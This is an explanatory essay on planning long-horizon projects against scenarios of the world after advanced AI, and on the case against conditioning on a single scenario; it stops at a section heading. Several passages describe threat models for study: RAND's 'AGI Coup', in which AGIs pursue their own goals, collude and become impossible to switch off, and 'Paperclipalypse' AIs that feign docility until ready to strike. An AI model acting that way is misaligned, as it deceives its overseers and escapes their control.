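# Planning by AI End-States: How Scenarios Guide Long-Horizon Decisions, and the Case Against Conditioning on Them

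## What does it mean to plan by AI end-states?

Planning by AI end-states is a way of choosing projects when nobody knows what advanced artificial intelligence will lead to. The planner describes a few states the world might settle into once AI systems outperform people at nearly everything, then chooses projects based on how well they would do in each. Forecasters, funders and strategists use the method mostly for work whose benefits are decades away.

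Michael Dickens, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (2026). He wants the future to go well for all sentient beings, including animals, and he lists different work for each of three futures. In one, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives late. In the other two, it arrives soon, and developers either are or are not on track to align it, which means giving it the goals they intend it to have.

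If ASI is a long way off, slow work has time to produce results. Dickens lists foundational research, moral philosophy, decision theory (the study of rational choice), theoretical approaches to alignment, traditional animal advocacy, and "moral circle expansion", the effort to widen the set of beings whose interests people count. If ASI is near and alignment is on track, he expects an aligned ASI to determine the shape of the future, so the goal is to influence its values. This means researching how to align ASI to the welfare of sentient beings, making today's language models friendlier to animals, and directing animal advocacy at the leading AI developers. Dickens doubts that philosophy can wait in this future for superintelligent assistants to do it better, as some people would argue, because he can't see how the world gets to a stable future with the foundational problems unsolved.

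He thinks none of that work will help if ASI is near and alignment is off track. In that case, the first job is to stop ASI from destroying everything of value, so he recommends campaigning for a pause in AI development, pushing for safety regulations, and doing alignment research.

Animal advocacy appears in two of these lists, aimed at a different audience in each. A thirty-year campaign to change public opinion on farming makes sense if there is time to finish it. With only five years, the same campaigner should perhaps talk to a few AI companies instead. Dickens argues that anyone who picks one of these approaches is making "an implicit bet on which future you'll find yourself in".

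Similar reasoning is common outside animal welfare. For governments, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* favours cooperative development when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy, a push for strategic advantage when timelines shorten, and a global moratorium when alignment is very hard or time is extremely short. The conclusions for animal welfare are disputed, however. James Faville, commenting under Dickens's post, disagreed with Dickens's inference from each of his three futures. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, tentatively concluded after about two days' work that the prospect of powerful AI did not yet warrant radical changes to the animal welfare field.

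### Scenarios, end-states and long projects

A scenario is a description of a possible future that people use to test plans. This usage predates the AI debate. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, requires scenarios to be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and distinguishes them from forecasts. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, defines a scenario more mechanically, as one combination of values for the main unknowns, such as when transformative AI arrives, how fast it then improves and how hard it is to make safe.

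An end-state is a narrower thing. It is a scenario that someone defines by the lasting arrangement of the world after advanced AI, leaving aside the path that led there. By this standard Dickens's futures are a mixed bag. "An aligned ASI determines the future" describes an end-state, or something close to one, and so does "ASI destroys all value". "Timelines are long" only gives a date. It leaves open who or what is in charge once ASI does arrive, which is a real gap if the project in question is supposed to pay off after that. (Convergence Analysis also writes of an "endgame", a state in which the risk of AI destroying humanity's future stays negligible for a very long time. That is an end-state somebody wants, and plenty of end-states are ones nobody wants.)

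A long-horizon project is one that is hard to redirect and whose main benefits come decades after it starts. People are drawn to planning such projects by end-states, probably mainly because feedback comes late. *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years* divides altruistic work by whether its benefits come before or after the transition to advanced AI. It says that work aimed at the earlier period has a track record and feedback loops, but must produce benefits quickly and probably won't have lasting effects. It also says that work aimed at the later period could matter enormously, but that it is hard to predict even whether the effects will be good or bad. For example, someone who distributes medicine can count the patients who recover, but someone who writes a constitution for a society that doesn't exist yet has no results to measure and has to rely on an imagined future instead.

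Changing course also means giving up a lot, so it makes sense to think hard about the destination first. Dickens says that in most fields a person can work more than 80,000 hours, or forty years at 2,000 hours a year, before further effort brings diminishing returns. He cites nothing for the figure, and it may be too high, but if it is even roughly right, a philosopher who retrains after fifteen years gives up the most productive part of a career.

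Much planning by AI end-states depends on how many powers govern the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes work on preventing autocracy, governing deep space and establishing rights for AI systems. It argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, since human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever can spend the most on computing gets the most thinking done. Suppose a team spends twenty years on a careful charter of AI rights. If one authority runs the world, the charter will have a large effect or none, depending on whether that authority adopts it. If a dozen powers run the world, some may adopt it while others ignore it.

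### One power or several

The standard term for the first case is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses it for a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

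Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than a world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart could each be a singleton. A singleton doesn't need a ruler. Bostrom counts a self-enforcing moral code that spreads everywhere, provided that its followers favour one another strongly enough to make joining in holdouts' interest, and that the code prescribes enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. He also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values. A singleton machine might leave daily life alone and enforce a few background conditions so quietly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

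All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every party would prefer to avoid. But a bad singleton can ruin a whole civilisation because it has no neighbours. When one state among many goes wrong, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open. He also thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable. The concept's whole appeal to a planner is this possible permanence, which would let a small influence on the founding last indefinitely. But because singletons can range from democracies to tyrannies, the concept alone gives a planner very little basis for judging whether a given project will do any good.

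A multipolar world is one in which several powerful actors or AI systems persist and none can overrule the rest. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes it as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The term comes from international relations. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), scholars in that field use it only for worlds with more than two centres of power and call a world with exactly two "bipolar". Discussions of AI often don't distinguish between the two.

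Whether an outcome is unipolar or multipolar depends on what one counts. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, so an outcome is unipolar if one of them shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Bostrom counts decision-making agencies at the top, and calls an outcome with only one a singleton. Ten superintelligences bound by one code they cannot break would be multipolar on the first count and might well be a singleton on the second. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two terms as ends of a spectrum and places a handful of governments with nationalised AI projects somewhere in the middle. Most published scenario sets, including CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, divide this spectrum into two categories.

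It is also unclear whether a multipolar world would last long enough to count as an end-state. In the discussion under *Pause at least after unipolarity*, one side holds that history tends towards a single power in the long run. A commenter quoted there replies that people suggest this more often than they demonstrate it, and that arrangements with many rivals have been quite durable among both sovereign states and plankton.

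### The arithmetic

Anyone who wants to score a project against end-states needs a little probability theory.

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's central question is how probable a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. If the chance that such a system ever exists is 50%, and the chance that one exists and ends up as the only dominant power is 20%, the conditional probability is 20 divided by 50, or 40%.

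Their model also shows how much such a probability depends on its inputs. The first AGI tries to disable its rivals before the second can put up a defence. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second system needs to prepare a defence. When the attack takes 6 units of time on average, the defence 3 and the lag 60, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. If the attack takes 30 and the lag is 15, with the defence still at 3, the probability drops to about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that nobody can assign precise values to these quantities.

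A project's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A project worth 100 in a scenario with a 30% chance and 10 in a scenario with a 70% chance has an expected value of 30 plus 7, or 37, though it won't be worth 37 in either scenario. *Better Futures*, Forethought's series of essays on the long-term future, uses this kind of calculation in part of its argument. It supposes that humanity's chance of surviving the century is above 80% but that the future, given survival, falls far short of what it could be. If the chance is 80% and the value given survival is 10 out of 100 (an invented figure), the expected value is 8. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10, whereas doubling the value given survival would raise it to 16.

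The values need as much care as the probabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. The expected share of aligned systems is then 10% whether a single AGI wins or many coexist. They nonetheless judge a large population safer, because about 10% of its systems would be aligned, so humanity would be sure of some powerful advocates and could join coalitions. They grant that constant war among the systems could reverse this judgment.

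Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about thirty of them happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one outcome is little evidence of it.

### Testing, weighting and betting

People use scenarios in at least three different ways, and a sentence like "if timelines are long, fund philosophy" fits all of them, which causes a good deal of confusion.

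Planners sometimes use scenarios only to find out what a plan depends on, which doesn't require estimating how likely each scenario is. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, republished by Kritik Bakış), Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds for American strategists and ask what policy would suit each one. In a world where superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing, they would have Washington tighten export controls on advanced chips as far as it can enforce them. In a world where breakthroughs are easy to copy because China has its own viable supply of computing hardware, the same controls become essentially useless.

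A planner can go further and weight the scenarios, giving each a probability and comparing projects by expected value. This requires at least rough numbers. Dickens gives none, but he relies on the idea of weighting when he says the community as a whole shouldn't bet everything on one future and should consider what balance to strike among the three.

The last use is to act as if one scenario were true. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that the best strategy for someone who assumes that a singleton is coming, and that aligning it takes extra effort, is to work on alignment while racing to build the singleton first, compromising on safety only as far as winning requires. This is hard to fault if a singleton is coming, but without that assumption, coming first no longer settles everything, and the case for cutting corners is much weaker.

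Weighting and betting can lead a planner to different projects even when the planner's beliefs stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dickens's three futures are long timelines (40% likely), alignment on track (35%) and a third future (25%). Moral philosophy is worth 10 if timelines are long and nothing otherwise, and work on what an aligned ASI cares about is worth 20 if alignment is on track and nothing otherwise. A planner who bets acts as if the most likely future were certain, and funds the philosophy. A planner who weights gets 4 for the philosophy and 7 for the ASI work, and funds the ASI work. Testing would only show that each project is worthless in two of the three futures, which might prompt someone to redesign both.

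Betting on one scenario can still be reasonable if the choice is deliberate. Dickens thinks individuals often do better to specialise, even though the community should spread its efforts. Convergence Analysis prefers measures that help under several strategies, but would consider going "all in" on one strategy where few such measures exist. The bet is a mistake when people make it by accident, because a scenario that began as a test has become so familiar that they treat it as a forecast.

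### What the method takes for granted

Weighting works only if, first, the probabilities are calibrated. In the example above, the choice changes if the chance that ASI comes soon with alignment on track is 15% rather than 35%, even if the other 20 points all go to the off-track future. Testing doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities at all, but betting on the likeliest scenario still requires knowing which one is likeliest.

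Planners also assume that the scenarios are independent of each other and of the choice being made. Sullivan and Feldman treat China's strategy and the difficulty of copying breakthroughs as separate questions, yet they say that Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up will be. If someone assigns probabilities to the two questions separately and then multiplies them, the result will be off. Planners also assume act-independence, meaning that the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the scenarios. Dickens's list puts this assumption in doubt. He recommends campaigning for a pause if timelines are short, but a successful campaign would make them longer, and long timelines call for a different list.

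The remaining assumption is that a small set of scenarios includes everything that matters to the decision. Dickens splits short timelines by whether alignment is on track but does not split long ones, though alignment could go well or badly there too. A reader named Benton commented that if alignment is on track, concentration of power becomes a more important problem, because an aligned ASI would make it worse. Dickens had not included a separate scenario for that, though he did ask which plausible futures people are neglecting and said he wanted to think more about it.

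## Which end-states do people use, and how do the sets differ?

Dickens sorts futures by when ASI arrives and whether developers can align it. Other writers sort them by who gains power, what governments do, or whether people end up better off. A planner who uses one of these sets also adopts its sorting criteria, so differences between futures that the criteria leave out won't affect the plan.

Aaronson and Barak, both theoretical computer scientists, modelled *Five Worlds of AI* on Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five worlds we might be living in, depending on the answers to some unsolved problems about computation and cryptography. Three questions distinguish the five AI worlds: whether AI progress stalls, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form if it doesn't, and whether people are better or worse off.

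If AI progress stalls fairly soon, the result is AI-Fizzle, where AI matters about as much as nuclear power has and most of its promise goes unfulfilled. If AI keeps improving and civilisation recognisably continues, the result is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. In both, AI is a tool with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution, but it reduces poverty in Futurama and brings mass surveillance, heavy job losses and riches for a tiny elite in AI-Dystopia. If civilisation doesn't recognisably continue, AIs have become something like a new species that improves itself without human help. In Singularia they look after us. In Paperclipalypse they wipe us out because they either oppose human existence or are indifferent to it.

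Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities and don't claim to cover everything. Their five AI worlds can mix, and humanity could move from one to another, unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, which rest on mathematical conjectures that exclude one another. The line between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is partly a matter of taste. When the physicist John Preskill asked under the post where he could find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson answered that it could be any of three of the five, depending on how one feels about being a cyborg. Planners living in Paperclipalypse could also mistake it for Futurama for a while, because its AIs may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike.

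### Who gains power

RAND, an American research organisation, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) for American policymakers, so the report sorts futures by what happens to American power. It combines two axes to get eight scenarios. The first is how concentrated AGI development is, with either one actor leading or several racing closely. The second is who gains from AGI, which could be the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops.

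Pavel and colleagues drafted these scenarios from existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest impact, including some improbable ones. They acknowledge that most interviewees were AI experts, so the set may lean towards technical factors. Three of the eight scenarios show how widely the set varies.

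In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of AI development and works closely with American companies. Rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, and the American government decides who else may have it.

The Wild Frontier makes the opposite technical assumption, that AGI is cheap and easy to copy. Corporations, criminals and states of all sizes run their own systems, some of them dangerous, and both the United States and its adversaries lose power to actors they can't control.

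In The AGI Coup, a few well-funded companies rush out systems without adequate safeguards. The systems begin to pursue their own goals, coordinate with one another and become so essential that nobody can switch them off. A coalition of AGIs eventually dominates world politics. The scenario depends on AGIs colluding effectively, and Pavel and colleagues assume they can do so on a larger scale than existing research has shown.

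The team that spends twenty years on a charter of AI rights would have to persuade one government in The New '90s and many owners of AGI in The Wild Frontier. After an AGI Coup, the AGIs would already hold power, and people might need a charter of their own rights instead.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote the scenario set *The future of AI* for policymakers. The set gives the pace of progress as much weight as the distribution of power. Its main axes are whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing actors develop advanced AI. These axes give four combinations, but the set has five scenarios, each with two endings.

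The numbers don't match because CFG built the scenarios from a longer list. It started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no questions can be answered in 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into roughly ten types, which it later reduced to five.

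Some of those cuts had little to do with likelihood. For example, CFG left out worlds where powerful open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anybody can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It granted that such worlds aren't unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is reasonable for a set meant to test policies, but it means that the number of scenarios, out of five, that contain a given disaster doesn't indicate how likely that disaster is.

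A scenario's two endings can also favor different projects. Plateau, for example, begins with AI hitting technical limits. In one ending, investment collapses, cheap small models spread, and society has time to adapt. In the other, the leading company's last huge training run succeeds, a competitor releases a comparable open-weight model, and outsiders remove its safeguards, which starts a wave of automated hacking. A project to support open-weight AI would look wise in the first ending and reckless in the second. Both endings stop in 2029, before a long-horizon project begun today would produce most of its benefits.

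Sets like these go out of date quickly. GO-Science, the British government's science office, published scenarios in 2023 and has already replaced them because AI and geopolitics have changed so much since. The new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, combines six uncertainties into five narratives. A ministry that reviews its policies regularly can switch sets every few years without much trouble, but someone who has already spent those years on a forty-year project may be stuck with choices based on the old set.

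### What people choose to do

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused mainly on the risk that humanity will lose control of AI, sort futures by how governments respond to advanced AI. In Light-Touch, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, roughly as they do now. In US National Project, the US government races to build ASI and control AI development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually stop it, perhaps for decades.

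Barnett and Scher rate each scenario low, mid or high for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and bad lock-in (the world getting stuck with harmful values or a tyrannical regime). The National Project gets high for everything except misuse. The Halt gets low for everything except lock-in, where it gets mid. The ratings measure how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Barnett and Scher favor the Halt and call the other three reckless, so a reader who disagrees with MIRI about how hard alignment is will probably disagree with many of the ratings.

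Barnett and Scher describe the four sometimes as scenarios and sometimes as strategies, and both words fit, but few are end-states. They don't expect Light-Touch to last, because they think governments will step in once AI becomes important to national security. They leave open how AI development should proceed after a Halt. A successful National Project comes closest to an end-state, since the United States could shut down every competing project and perhaps force other nations into an American-led order. But Barnett and Scher think it would take something like a miracle for the project's ASI to do what its developers intended.

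Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two futures that people might want. One is Tool AI, in which advanced but controllable systems, often with a narrow purpose, speed up progress without replacing human judgment. The other is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration of technology. Both are meant to be desirable, so testing a project against them shows how it would do if things go fairly well. A planner needs another set to see how it would do otherwise. Barnett and Scher also discuss defensive acceleration, but only as a possible remedy within Light-Touch. They are pessimistic about it because some weapons, particularly biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

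### What the machines can do

Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, focuses mainly on what limits the machines themselves and less on politics. In his upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. In the ecosystem scenario, many AI systems depend on one another, and people depend on them so heavily that shutting them down is no more practical than shutting down the power grid. In the multipolar scenario, machines might be able to take over, but treaties or competition prevent any one of them from doing so. In the singleton scenario, one machine takes over after gaining what Takahashi calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can effectively counter every move its opponents could make.

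Six constraints determine which of these scenarios comes about: whether a machine can act autonomously, whether it can improve its own design, how much computation it can get per unit of energy, how fast it can renew its hardware, how large a lead it needs over rivals, and how much the speed of light delays it when its parts are far apart. A singleton has to overcome or avoid all six.

The table puts the sets side by side.

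| Set | Date | Purpose | What generates the scenarios | Number | Probabilities | End-state, path or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi | 2018 | Find the technical branch points | Six constraints on machines | 4 | None | End-states |
| Aaronson and Barak | 2023 | Make assumptions in the AI debate explicit | How far AI gets; whether civilisation continues; whether people gain | 5 | None | Mostly end-states, though the world may move between them |
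| Pavel and colleagues | 2025 | Prepare American policymakers | Concentration of development; who gains power | 8 | None | End-states by name, though some describe a crisis |
| CFG | 2025 | Stress-test policies | Pace of progress; distribution of power; nine underlying questions | 5, with 10 endings | None; not meant as predictions | Paths to about 2029 |
| Barnett and Scher | 2025 | Organise research and argue for a Halt | How governments respond | 4 | None; risk ratings instead | Policies and paths |
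| Foresight Institute | 2025 | Show desirable, realistic futures | Kind of technology people develop | 2 | Calls both plausible | Paths |

### One world under several labels

If a treaty stopped the development of more powerful AI for fifty years, Barnett and Scher would call the result a Halt. In Pavel and colleagues' set, it would belong in the column where development stops. The nearest scenario there is The Corked Bottle, although in that scenario the United States and China both sign the treaty and then quietly get around it. Takahashi would call the same world multipolar, because the treaty would have stopped any machine from gaining a decisive advantage. Aaronson and Barak wonder in passing whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat", which suggests they would classify it as AI-Fizzle.

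The label a planner gives a scenario can change what they do. Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is "not terribly important" in AI-Fizzle, which is sensible if AI has hit a technical wall. But in the treaty world, regulation is the only thing limiting AI. A funder who classified that world as AI-Fizzle might stop paying for the treaty's inspectors.

"Singleton" has the opposite problem, because it covers very different worlds. In Bostrom's sense, a world democracy that uses AI as a tool and a rogue AI that has killed everyone are both singletons. Aaronson and Barak would put the first in Futurama, if life there is good, and the second in Paperclipalypse. Takahashi uses "singleton" more narrowly, for a single superintelligence that has gained a decisive advantage, so a world democracy run by people wouldn't count.

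The AGI Coup is hard to classify, even within the set it comes from. Pavel and colleagues list it among the futures in which one actor leads, even though several companies build the AGIs and several AGIs take over. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would presumably call the result multipolar, while Bostrom could call it a singleton if the AGIs' coalition was united enough to act as one agency. If one forecaster gives a singleton a 60% chance and another gives it 20%, they may expect the same events and differ only in how they define the term.

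### Is a single power the natural resting point?

The sets that sort futures by concentration of power treat a world with one power and a world with several as two possible end-states. Some people think that only the world with one power can last. If they are right, a multipolar world is temporary, and someone planning for the very long run could mostly ignore it.

They argue first that a world of hostile powers could avoid ever becoming unipolar only if those powers kept armies and missiles pointed at each other forever, on Earth and later in space, while building ever more capable AI. Either no power could ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or any that did would have to decline to use the advantage every time. The powers could also never make a peace so thorough that it included a common authority over weapons.

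The argument is partly that even a small chance of change adds up over time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a multipolar world has a 10% chance of becoming unipolar each decade, and that a unipolar world never changes back. The multipolar world has a 59% chance of lasting fifty years, but only a 12% chance of lasting two hundred. A smaller chance per decade would only slow this decline, unless it kept shrinking over time.

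The expectation of eventual unipolarity depends heavily on the assumption that unipolar worlds never change back. In the 1990s the United States had no serious military rival, and three decades later it does. People who expect eventual unipolarity reply that they mean something stronger, a worldwide monopoly on force enforced by AI. Nobody has ever had such a monopoly, so the claim that it would be permanent is based on theory.

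The historical evidence is mixed too. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and about seven share its territory today, nearly all of them members of the EU or NATO. But the territory has not consolidated into one state, and the number of sovereign states worldwide has grown since 1945 as empires broke up.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that unipolarity may seem natural because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Describing a world run by a single government or a single AI only requires saying what the ruler wants, while describing a stable world of forty powers requires explaining what each wants, what they trade, and why none cheats. People find the second task hard, give up, and may conclude that no such world could exist.

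RAND's scenarios fit this suspicion fairly well. Pavel and colleagues describe a rivalry between two AGI powers as precarious and The Wild Frontier as highly chaotic, and they don't explain how either would become stable. But they may have described them this way because such worlds really are unstable. Ngo's point is a reason to put less trust in the feeling that unipolarity is inevitable, but it doesn't show how long a multipolar world would last.

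An intelligent person can find a multipolar world obviously unsustainable and be wrong for at least fifty years, as Bertrand Russell was. In 1951 he predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse of the population, or a world government. He thought that once the Soviet Union had a large stock of atomic bombs, its quarrel with the West would lead to atomic war. None of the three outcomes came about. Some people who share his general outlook say this is because military technology advanced more slowly than he expected, so neither side found a reliable defence against missiles. They expect AI to speed it up again. Others reply that bombs became about a thousand times more powerful and the balance still held, partly because the two sides agreed by treaty to limit missile defences. Russell hadn't allowed for that kind of cooperation.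 One case can't settle which explanation is right.

Takahashi offers a technical reason to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. To dominate its rivals, a machine has to predict what they will do, and for many problems the computing power this requires grows much faster than the size of the problem. If each extra step of foresight doubles the computation, a machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power can predict only about ten steps further ahead. Takahashi still allows for a "frozen accident", in which one machine gets ahead by luck and makes its lead permanent before the others can catch up. The outcome then depends mainly on how long leads last, as it does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. But Takahashi assumes from the start that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power even out, and both assumptions favour worlds with many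 powers.

Even if the world ends up unipolar, it may take a long time to get there. At the invented rate of 10% per decade, a multipolar world has a 73% chance of lasting thirty years. Somebody whose project would pay off by then should plan mainly for a world with several powers. There is more reason to care about the single power that might follow if the goal is to influence the next thousand years.

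## How does scenario planning work, and does it improve decisions?

Scenario planning tests long projects against imagined futures. Herman Kahn developed it at RAND in the 1950s for the American military, writing accounts of the future as though people living in it had written them. Kahn and his co-author Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. A bare end-state like "one power governs the world" doesn't describe the events that lead to it, so it leaves out most of what Kahn wanted a scenario for.

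According to *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience* (McKiernan, 2016), Ted Newland brought scenarios to the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack and others refined them. In the early 1970s Shell's planners wrote several scenarios. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's leaders had already thought through such a disruption. The method then spread quickly. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981.

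Shell is still the usual example, but it is only one case. Shell had imagined an oil crisis and coped well when one came, but this account leaves out the companies that prepared carefully for something else.

### The standard procedure

The planner starts from a decision that somebody has to make, called the focal decision. For the team considering twenty years of work on a charter of AI rights, that decision is whether to commit those years, and to what kind of charter.

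The team then lists the driving forces, meaning whatever could change how the project turns out. These might include the cost of computing, how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether the public comes to believe that AI systems can suffer. Some forces are fairly predictable and go into every scenario as background. From the rest, the team picks the two that are most uncertain and matter most to the decision. Suppose these are whether one authority or several powers govern the world after AGI, and whether those in charge think AI systems have interests worth protecting. Two answers to each question give four combinations, and the team writes a story about how the world gets to each one.

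The IPCC requires these stories to be plausible and consistent. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) add in *Polyscene* that each story should be relevant to the decision and challenge what the organisation already expects, and that the set should contain substantially different futures.

Next comes the test of plans. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare the scenarios to wind tunnels, in which planners check whether a strategy can withstand turbulence. The charter might fare like this:

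| | Those in charge care about AI interests | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| **One authority** | It adopts the charter and enforces it everywhere | The charter has no effect |
| **Several powers** | Some adopt it, in versions that conflict | One small state may adopt it while the others carry on as before |

A single document that people must accept whole works well in only one of the four scenarios, so the team might write separate clauses that a court, a company or a small state could adopt on its own.

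The last step is to choose signposts, which are early events that would suggest which story is coming true. If a government took over its country's leading AI developer, for example, the team might shift some effort towards persuading that government. Signposts matter a lot for a long-horizon project because they may be the only feedback anyone gets for years, but they help only if the team can still change its plans when it sees one.

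Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for American transport agencies that applied the test to a real list of projects. Each expert read about one scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it with a group. The expert then divided 100 points among the proposed investments by how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Afterwards all the groups met and looked for robust investments, meaning those useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

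### Using more than two uncertainties

Combining two uncertainties produces four scenarios, few enough for people to remember, but the scenarios then differ mainly in those two respects. The charter team's grid leaves out how soon AGI arrives, although a twenty-year charter is no use if the important decisions are made in year six.

Morphological methods allow many more parameters. The planner lists every parameter and its possible values, then considers all the combinations. Ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations (5^10). Nobody can read that many scenarios, so the planner looks for pairs of values that can't go together, such as "no country has advanced AI" and "AI runs most of the economy". Ten parameters make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so the planner has to make 1,125 judgements, which is tedious but possible. Ruling out one pair of values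 removes 390,625 scenarios. The planner then groups or samples the remaining scenarios. CFG reduced 512 combinations to five scenarios in much the same way, on a smaller scale.

Kilian and colleagues built AI scenarios from 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. A Convergence Analysis post by Corin Katzke points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. A reader replied that this was too harsh, because experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about what would follow if it came early. Katzke thought this was a good point but noted that experts would have as many as 91 pairwise relationships between parameters to agree on.

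Planners can avoid the combinations by looking at one parameter at a time, as Hua and Belfield did in a study of European competition law, where their parameters would have given 486 combinations. But the effect of one parameter can depend on another. For example, most people worried about AI would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five, but some of them might prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy.

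Morphological methods also produce a combination of conditions without a story of how the world reaches it, as Abdelwahed and colleagues observe. Planners who think in end-states may not mind, but without that story they will find it harder to choose signposts. Abdelwahed and colleagues try to supply the story by having a program search for chains of events. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. The program found eight narratives, which together put five pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and all three were among the five the program had found.

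This result is promising, but the researchers published it in 2026, after those wars, and knowing about them may have influenced the rules they wrote for the program. The program also doesn't rank its narratives, so a government that received the list in 2021 would have had five possible wars to prepare for and no indication of which were most likely.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Many practitioners would leave the list unranked. They think a scenario only has to be plausible, meaning that it could happen, and that planners should treat every scenario in the set as equally plausible. They also worry that people who see probabilities will plan for the most likely scenario and forget the others. Any one detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, so a realistic probability could make a useful scenario look silly.

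Advanced AI poses a further problem because forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, and nobody has those frequencies for it. Katzke notes that we can't count how many times humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI and how many times it hasn't.

A planner who refuses to give probabilities still has to choose something, and the choice implies odds. In the earlier example with Dickens's three futures, philosophy was worth 10 if timelines were long, and work on an aligned ASI's values was worth 20 if alignment was on track. The ASI work therefore has the higher expected value whenever the on-track future is more than half as likely as long timelines. Someone who funds it without giving probabilities is acting as if that were true, perhaps without having asked whether they believe it.

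Planners who don't choose weights often end up with equal ones. In the transport workshops, for example, an investment is robust if it is useful in "most" scenarios, meaning more than half of them, with each scenario counted equally. The result can then change when someone divides the same possibilities differently. With equal weights on the three futures, philosophy is worth about 3.3 and the ASI work about 6.7. If the planner splits long timelines into two futures, one where alignment eventually goes well and one where it doesn't, both are worth 5. If long timelines are split three ways, philosophy is worth 6 and the ASI work 4.

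A planner can avoid some of this by looking for a plan that does acceptably in every scenario, if one exists. This is the idea behind robust decision making. But someone still has to decide which scenarios to include, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

When no plan does well in every scenario, I think the critics of refusing to judge likelihoods are right. Convergence Analysis accepts that if a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, somebody has to judge which group is more likely.

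The judgement can be rough. The planner choosing between philosophy and the ASI work only needs to know whether one future is more than half as likely as another, which is much easier to argue about than whether its probability is 35% or 40%.

### Working back from an acceptable end-state

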